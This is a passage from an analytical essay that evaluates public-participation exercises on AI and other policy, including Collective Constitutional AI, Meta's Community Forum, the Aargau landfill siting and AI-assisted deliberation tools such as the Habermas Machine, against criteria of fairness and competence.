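Anthropic trains its AI model Claude partly with a "constitution", a list of principles for choosing between possible answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to let the public write one, which Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project. Participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's.

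The sample consisted of 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, because the survey company's tools did not allow it. The researchers screened out anyone who had neither read news about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, since a pilot without this screen had produced poor data. They assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But about four in ten had not, and a chatbot may affect them too. The researchers recommend explaining AI at greater length to communities that know little about it, and they could have done so here.

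Voting on statements should let many people raise points, but a voting requirement and moderation limited this. Participants contributed 1,127 statements, an average of more than one each, and cast 38,252 votes. Each had to vote on 30 statements, or on all there were if fewer, before adding one, and only 275 statements remained after moderation. Many of the rest were duplicates or nonsense. Others were removed because they did not suit Anthropic's training method. For example, "The AI should report illegal activity" was removed because the model has no means of reporting anything. That is a sensible reason for leaving it out of a constitution, but it also removed a view about what AI ought to do, and no participant had the chance to argue for it.

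Participants had almost no way to question one another's reasons. Someone who disagreed with a statement could vote against it or submit a rival one, but could not ask its writer to explain it. The instructions and page of common questions included no expert evidence. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that examples of a model's behaviour would have helped people connect abstract principles with results, and that deliberation might have given "a more reflective public voice".

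To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns and scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus":

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

A statement with 86% agreement in both groups scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. One with 99% in the larger group and 70% in the smaller scores 0.69. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first would be included, even though nearly nine in ten people overall would have agreed with the second. This scoring method protects a minority from being outvoted and suits Webler's preference for consensus, but the researchers, not the participants, chose it. They set the cut-off so that the public constitution would have 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's existing one. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to the model. Huang and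 colleagues describe no step in which participants approved the result.

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions overlapped by about half. The public one put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The models did about equally well in language and mathematics, and the public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. Participants' statements changed how a working system behaved, which is unusually direct uptake, but the system was a research model. Anthropic later added one principle from the work, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In its acknowledgements, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) thanks Anthropic staff and external reviewers but does not mention a public process, so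 it is unclear whether the 2023 results still had any influence.

Participants may notice the lack of exchange. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) reports a rerun of the Polis process with a similar sample. The Polis participants gave lower ratings on questions about legitimacy than people who had used the researchers' own method, in which participants describe a value in a conversation and others vote on which values are wiser. Because the researchers were testing a method they had invented, the comparison needs to be repeated by someone else.

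More recently, Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI. This greatly increases the number of participants, but a survey is less like a discussion. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) tries to recover the reasons behind people's views. In one version, an AI agent interviews each participant and then represents that person in a discussion with other agents, which play the public, governments and companies. In another, the participant joins the discussion directly. An interview can record a reason that a vote can't, but the opponent who challenges that reason is simulated. Anyone choosing a model for an alignment assembly should also judge OpenAI's collective alignment work and the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues by these criteria.

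### Meta's Community Forum

On the last weekend of October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave. Meta, which owns Facebook, organised the forum with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. The results appear in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) by Chang, Ciesla and colleagues.

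Meta chose the countries, all of which have many Meta users. The polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its online panels there, and 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and assigned the others to a control group, of whom 1,108 answered both surveys without joining the forum. Chang and colleagues call the results generalisable to the four populations. The control group can't establish this because its members had also said they were interested, so comparing it with the participants can't show how people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots differ from people who aren't. The weighting corrects for age, gender, education and, in the United States, race, but participants' enthusiasm for technology could still differ from the public's.

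The agenda consisted of 38 policy proposals, and the published design includes no way to add another. Meta looks for topics that are significant, difficult and broad enough to affect more than one product. The forum's twelve topics did not include whether Meta should put chatbots in its apps at all. Participants agreed on questions for the experts and could say what they wanted to tell technology companies. Privacy and data security came up in those messages, but only after participants had finished discussing the agenda.

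The forum's strength was the information it gave participants. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials, which gave arguments for and against each proposal, and competing experts answered the groups' questions. Participants still knew little about some relevant facts afterwards. The share who could say what kind of data large language models learn from rose in every country, but only to between 21% and 41%. These weak quiz results suggest that one weekend was short for 38 proposals, but they do not by themselves lower the rating.

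*Beyond Polarization* (2026), which draws on the forum's data, reports that the groups were small, with 5 to 12 people. Software managed the queue of speakers and prompted people who had been silent. After the discussions, each participant answered the survey privately. One proposal would let chatbots use past conversations if users know about it and can delete their history. Spanish participants' average support for this proposal rose from 7.32 to 8.15 out of 10, while the control group's fell from 7.33 to 7.17. The estimated effect of the weekend is the difference between the two changes, 0.83 + 0.16 = 0.99 points.

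Chang and colleagues give this calculation for 36 ratings in each country. Of the 144 results, 30 are statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about seven. The forum therefore seems to have changed some opinions, but it had no detectable effect on opinions of most proposals. The reasons for the changes are harder to find. *Beyond Polarization* uses the data only to study overall changes of opinion, because the 2023 transcripts could not be matched cleanly to the survey questions.

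Private answers put participants under less pressure to conform than the Belgian vote did, because nobody in the room can see how they answer. Such pressure was a worry at Castelfranco. But participants never had to reconcile their answers. A majority in every country wanted chatbots to prioritize standard responses that do not rely on user data, and a larger majority accepted the use of online activity with permission. A poll leaves the sponsor to decide how these views fit together, which a citizens' panel would have had to do itself.

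When the results of Meta's 2023 forum on generative AI came out, Broxmeyer (2024) wrote for Meta in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that its teams were reviewing the findings, but made no specific commitment. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, credits the forum with influencing user notifications, chatbot memory and a more neutral default style. It cites an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users are aware of it. Support for that proposal was between 74% and 84%, and support for a version that also let users see and delete their history was between 78% and 88%. Meta says that participants wanted controls, but leaves out the majority for standard responses. It also doesn't say what it had planned before the forum, so an outsider can't tell which decisions the public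 changed.

Stanford has since used the format for other sponsors and subjects. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on proposals in Colorado's law on automated decisions, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. A Meta forum on AI wearables followed in November. Its participants considered who should decide on the use of AI glasses in different environments (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026), so the agenda at least included the question of who holds the power.

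The Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, also held in November 2025, had six corporate sponsors, which Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists as Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Outside bodies, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials, and some supplied experts. The 503 participants, from India and the United States, favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were open to using them for riskier tasks with safeguards, such as asking the user's approval before completing an action. With six sponsors, no single company can as easily shape the exercise around its own product. However, the questions were still ones the industry was already considering, and shared sponsorship makes it harder to trace how the results are used. Executives from Cohere and Meta welcomed the results in the announcement, but neither said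 which finding their company would act on or by when.

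## Why a high score can mislead

None of the three AI exercises earned "met" on more than one of the eight questions. A better-designed exercise could earn it on all eight and still deserve some doubt. Experts may have settled too much before the participants arrived, or the people involved may have had a different idea of a good process. The organisers may have left out many of the people affected. Software may have done work meant for the participants.

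### Experts who settle too much in advance

In the early 1990s the Swiss canton of Aargau had to find a site for a landfill. Renn's team ran the search with a three-stage procedure that Renn and Webler had designed to be both fair and competent. Renn and Webler (1992), in *Anticipating conflicts*, had already illustrated it with a plan for sewage sludge. Rippe and Schaber (1999), in *Democracy and Environmental Decision-Making*, describe the stages:

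1. Analysts ask interest groups what they value, arrange each group's answers in a "value tree", and revise it until the group is satisfied. They then merge the trees into one, which all the groups check.
2. Experts in groups of three or four judge how each option would perform on each value. The further a group's judgement lies from the median, the more it has to justify it. The experts end either in agreement or with a statement of their dissenting views.
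3. Citizens chosen by lot study the options and the experts' judgements, add concerns of their own if they wish, and make a recommendation.

Keller and Poferl (2000) report in *Habermas fightin’ waste* that 104 citizens in Aargau compared 13 possible sites. Eight came from each community with a potentially suitable site. Rippe and Schaber instead count about 80 people from 11 communities, after a twelfth refused to take part.

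The citizens met in four committees over six months. At first they suspected a psychological trick to calm the public, and 80% thought their own community unsuitable. By the end all four committees had ranked the small township of Schinznach first, and some members from Schinznach agreed. The committees' delegates then met to make a joint recommendation. The agreement nearly collapsed because delegates from communities high on the lists began defending their home towns. Eventually the delegates chose Schinznach too, and the administration accepted the recommendation.

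This exercise would probably score well on most of the eight questions. Keller and Poferl nevertheless think such procedures have a fault that better moderators can't fix. The organisers separate facts from values and leave the facts to experts. But experts assessing a landfill site have to decide which effects to count, which probabilities to ignore and how far to trace causes. These decisions involve values, but citizens receive them as findings. The task also limits the debate, because citizens who are asked to choose a site can't easily argue that the canton should produce less waste.

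Keller and Poferl's most detailed example is a discussion of herbicide-resistant genetically modified plants, held by a social science research centre in Berlin from 1991 to 1993. Industry, scientists, government, and citizens' and environmental groups took part. The organisers concluded that the plants carried no special risks compared with conventionally bred ones, and that there was therefore no scientific reason to oppose them. The environmental groups walked out before the end, and the organisers attributed this to fundamentalism. Keller and Poferl think that calling people fundamentalists was a way of excluding those who understood risk differently.

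The Berlin case supports Keller and Poferl's argument better than the Aargau case does, where the procedure started with values and citizens did the final weighing. The argument is also hard to test. If people agree, Keller and Poferl can say the organisers avoided or disguised the real conflict about risk, and if the talks fail, they can say discussion was never going to resolve it.

The organisers saw Aargau differently. Renn, Webler and Kastenholz (1996), in *Procedural and Substantive Fairness in Landfill Siting*, present it as discourse ethics in practice, with checks for competence and for a fair result. Webler, Kastenholz and Renn, in *Public Participation in Impact Assessment*, use it to show how people with different interests can learn to solve a shared problem. Their best reply to Keller and Poferl is probably in Renn, Kastenholz and colleagues (1998), *Abfallpolitik im kooperativen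 Diskurs*, where they argue that technical expertise can't make a decision legitimate without public values, but that public perceptions rest partly on bias and false assumptions. This seems right for plain errors, since somebody has to correct a resident who is wrong about which way the groundwater flows, but it doesn't explain who should decide how many years of flow to consider.

Rippe and Schaber think the three-stage model is fairer than conventional participation, and they were impressed that so many citizens changed their minds. But they object that it takes too much time for regular use and that the panel only gave advice. About 30% of the Aargau participants regarded the process as a game, and members from Schinznach might have been less generous if their vote had actually brought the landfill there. Giving panels real power wouldn't solve this, because interest groups would then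 lobby the members. Rippe and Schaber would therefore keep panels as advisers on exceptional local disputes and use referendums for national questions. Agreement on an advisory panel may thus be weaker than it looks, and most panels on AI are advisory.

Leaving factual questions to experts is harder when they disagree, as they do about AI. Some think advanced systems could escape human control, while others regard this as a distraction from present harms. Suppose four groups of experts rate the danger of a system from 0 to 10, and three say 2 and one says 9. The median is 2, so under the Aargau procedure the fourth group has to do most of the explaining. This is sensible if that group has misread a table, but if it has counted a rare disaster that the others left out, the panel also needs to hear the others explain why. How much weight to give a rare disaster is partly a question of values,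 so the experts shouldn't settle it among themselves.

The competence criterion can accommodate this, since it requires participants to hear the range of expert opinion and the uncertainty of the facts. On an issue like this, a report that leaves the experts' disagreement open may be more competent than one that resolves it. After the exercise, the evaluator can ask experts from the minority side to mark everything the briefing treated as settled, then check the transcripts to see whether members disputed any of it. The evaluator can also check whether the panel could have answered "none of these". Emmenegger (2026) reports that expert authority still dominates the framing of problems about nuclear waste, despite formal commitments to participation.

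### People who want a different kind of process

Webler and Tuler's watershed study used Q method to identify four views of a good process. The 21 planners and activists ranked 51 statements against one another while imagining a plan for a river basin with 159,000 residents. Q method groups people whose whole rankings are similar, whereas ordinary factor analysis groups questions that attract similar answers. Each factor in Q method is therefore a group's typical ranking.

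Seven people fitted best with the view that a process should above all be credible and legitimate, so that the public accepts the plan. Five wanted a technically competent plan based on evidence. Three cared most about fair democratic deliberation, and five about constructive dialogue and education. One person fitted none of these. Webler and Tuler report the following rankings, among others, with +5 as the most important:

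| Statement | Legitimacy | Evidence | Fair deliberation | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justify every decision with evidence | −5 | +5 | 0 | −1 |
| Give everyone an equal chance to put concerns on the agenda | −3 | +2 | +5 | +2 |
| Be totally open at every step | +4 | −3 | +4 | −4 |
| Have peers review expert knowledge | −2 | −2 | −5 | 0 |
| Rely mainly on consensus for important decisions | −1 | −1 | −5 | 0 |

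A low number does not necessarily mean that people opposed a statement, because they had to rank something last. Still, the bottom two rows fit poorly with the 1995 criteria, which require expert reports to be reviewed and repeatedly call for consensus. The group that cared most about fairness ranked both statements at −5. According to Webler and Tuler, people worried that participants would misuse consensus strategically, at the expense of the environment.

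The statements came from interviews for the pair's earlier study of forest planning, with Krueger, which found five views of participation. One centered on popular legitimacy through consensus, another on an ideological discussion among a core of stakeholders, and a third on fair, high-quality deliberation involving all parts of society. In the fourth, participation was a power struggle. The fifth combined leadership and compromise with insights from a wide range of the public. People disagree in similar ways about where to put unwanted facilities. Linnerooth-Bayer and Fitzgerald, in *Conflicting Views on Fair Siting*, find that some people consider a mutually beneficial bargain fair, while others prefer a more authoritative procedure led by experts. They think a siting process can win general support only if it compromises between these ideas of fairness.

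A standard usually doesn't need everyone's agreement. A judge who takes bribes does wrong even where people expect it. Planners' rankings may also reflect their own interests. Letting the public decide what technical information to gather ranked low in all four views, and it would take control away from planners.

But disagreement is harder to dismiss under Webler's criteria, which draw on Habermas's view that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it in a practical discourse. He meant the agreement people would reach after an open discussion, whereas the 21 people in the study ranked their statements individually. The study therefore doesn't refute the criteria, but a sponsor who announces a high score may not impress people who wanted something else.

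Webler and Tuler advise planners to ask participants what they want from a process. An evaluator can do the same before the exercise begins by asking participants to rank a dozen statements, and then check whether the verdict is the same under each view that emerges. Suppose the welfare panel closes one session to the press so that benefit claimants can speak freely. People who hold the dialogue view would probably not mind, but those who rank openness highly might consider it a serious failing. The evaluator should report both judgements.

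### People who have no seat

An exercise can give everyone in its chosen population an equal chance to attend and still exclude most of the people affected, because the sponsor often chooses that population.

In Aargau it was fairly clear who would live near the landfill, and every community with a possible site could have the same number of seats. The people an AI system affects can't be identified by where they live. Collective Constitutional AI sampled only American adults, though people elsewhere use Claude. An AI system may also affect people who never use it, such as a job applicant whose letter an employer's software has rejected.

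One defense of national panels is that a government has authority only over its own territory, and that its citizens are the people who can hold it to account. This is a good argument in the case of the city's welfare system, but a weaker one for a company that sells one model in a hundred countries and consults the public in only one.

Wider attendance can make the discussion less equal. The Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis brought together people from around the world with English as the common language, which gave English speakers easier access to the information.

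Even inside one city, a fair lottery can miss the people with most at stake. Suppose that 2,000 of the city's 100,000 residents claim benefits, which is 2%, and that the organisers draw 40 names. The chance that no claimant is among them is

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

If claimants accept invitations half as often as other residents, they make up about 1% of those willing to serve, and the chance that a panel includes no claimants rises to about 67%.

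The city could reserve eight of the 40 seats for claimants. Each claimant would then be about 12 times as likely to get a seat as any other resident, so residents would no longer have an equal chance of selection in the simplest sense. A claimants' association could fill the reserved seats by nominating people who know the subject, but Renn and Webler preferred a lottery, partly because representatives of organised groups have positions to defend and less freedom to change their minds. All four groups in the watershed study ranked special representation for landowners at −5, but this is not strong evidence against reserving seats for claimants, since landowners seldom struggle to be heard.

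A separate lottery among claimants would avoid the nomination problem. The focus groups that the 2025 book's editors recommend seem better for people who are not on any list or would not speak up in a mixed group. The panel should then have to respond to what the focus groups said, because otherwise the organisers could hold the groups and ignore what they said.

Before looking at attendance figures, the evaluator should list everyone the system would affect: users, people it makes decisions about, and workers whose jobs it changes, wherever they live. The list should state whether each group had seats on the panel, a separate hearing or neither. The evaluator should be especially suspicious of a recommendation that shifts burdens onto a group that had neither, even if the panel was unanimous.

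### Software that does the deliberating

Organisers can now use AI to moderate discussions, summarise them and draft conclusions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built the Habermas Machine to find common ground between people who disagree. In their experiments, each person in a group of up to five wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.

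The system combined the predicted rankings as if they were votes, using a method in which a draft that beats every other draft head-to-head wins. Participants then ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to produce revised drafts, which participants also ranked. Finally, they chose between the first winner and the revised one. The procedure took about 15 minutes per question, and the participants never spoke to one another.

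Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and the machine took seconds rather than minutes to write them. Groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their size, while the revised ones gave minorities extra weight. The results held up in a demographically representative British sample. Tessler and colleagues used a language model that was already small and dated by 2024, so poor drafting is unlikely to be the lasting problem with such tools.

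Gelauff and colleagues (2023) found that participants on Stanford's online platform rated discussions with an automated moderator about as highly as those with a human one. These ratings measure satisfaction, which the Italian jurors also expressed even though some spoke more than others.

A machine moderator could meet the fairness criterion in principle, but only if participants can choose it and check on it, as well as being treated equally by it. If a vendor's system comes preinstalled with no human alternative, the exercise fails on this point, however even-handed the system is. Equal treatment can also be too crude. Stanford's platform gives everyone in a small group the same speaking time, but DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* objects that some people need longer to make a point and others prefer to listen first.

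If the Habermas Machine predicts people's rankings of drafts less accurately when they write in a non-standard dialect, those people will have less influence on which drafts the group sees. Participants can't detect this from the statement. An evaluator can check for it by comparing each person's predicted and actual rankings to see whether the errors are concentrated in one group.

Summaries make claims harder to challenge. When software composes a sentence from five people's opinions, nobody vouches for it, at least until the participants adopt it. They can criticise the sentence, as they did in the experiments, but they can't question the person whose reason it contains. Challenging a claim gets harder as more people take part. Organisers could divide 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, combine the tables' statements in groups of ten, and then combine the ten results. An objection from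 one table would have to be kept in all three rounds of drafting to reach the final statement. Participants could trace where it was dropped only if the organisers published the statements from every round.

There is still a considerable case for such tools. They could include far more people than a human mediator can handle, and a shy person may write what she would not say in front of confident strangers. Most participants in the 2024 experiments liked the process and almost never felt unwanted pressure. Translation and summaries can also help people who meet in person. A 40-member citizens' assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, worked in seven languages. At the end of the day, each member received a summary in their own language that a facilitator had reviewed.

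DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, accepts uses like these. Its summary paper, *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), argues that an assembly should leave its members better able to reason, listen and reach a shared judgement. The test is whether people keep an ability when the tool is gone. Transcription and translation take little away. Having AI write a first summary takes away some practice, which may be acceptable if members can question and rewrite the summary. Having AI interpret or facilitate the discussion removes what DemocracyNext thinks deliberation is for. It doubts that the Habermas Machine's procedure counts as deliberation, since people never meet.

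DemocracyNext acknowledges that researchers have tested few of these tools in this way, so it has to infer most of their effects. Its evidence of lost skill comes partly from a study of mathematics and reading, in which people did worse without AI after using it for ten minutes. Those tasks are quite different from the work of a citizens' assembly. DemocracyNext also leaves open the trade-off of accepting a better recommendation that members understand but could not have written themselves. A city that needs a decision on its welfare system may reasonably accept one.

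The 1995 criteria apply to the process, not to what members can do afterwards, so they don't settle this trade-off. But they require that members can challenge claims, and an evaluator can test this. Members should have the original contributions beside any machine summary, know which contributions each sentence is based on, and be able to reject the summary. Afterwards, the evaluator can ask several members separately why the panel recommended what it did and what the best objection was. If they can only repeat the software's wording, "met" is too generous a rating for deciding, even if they all voted for the text.
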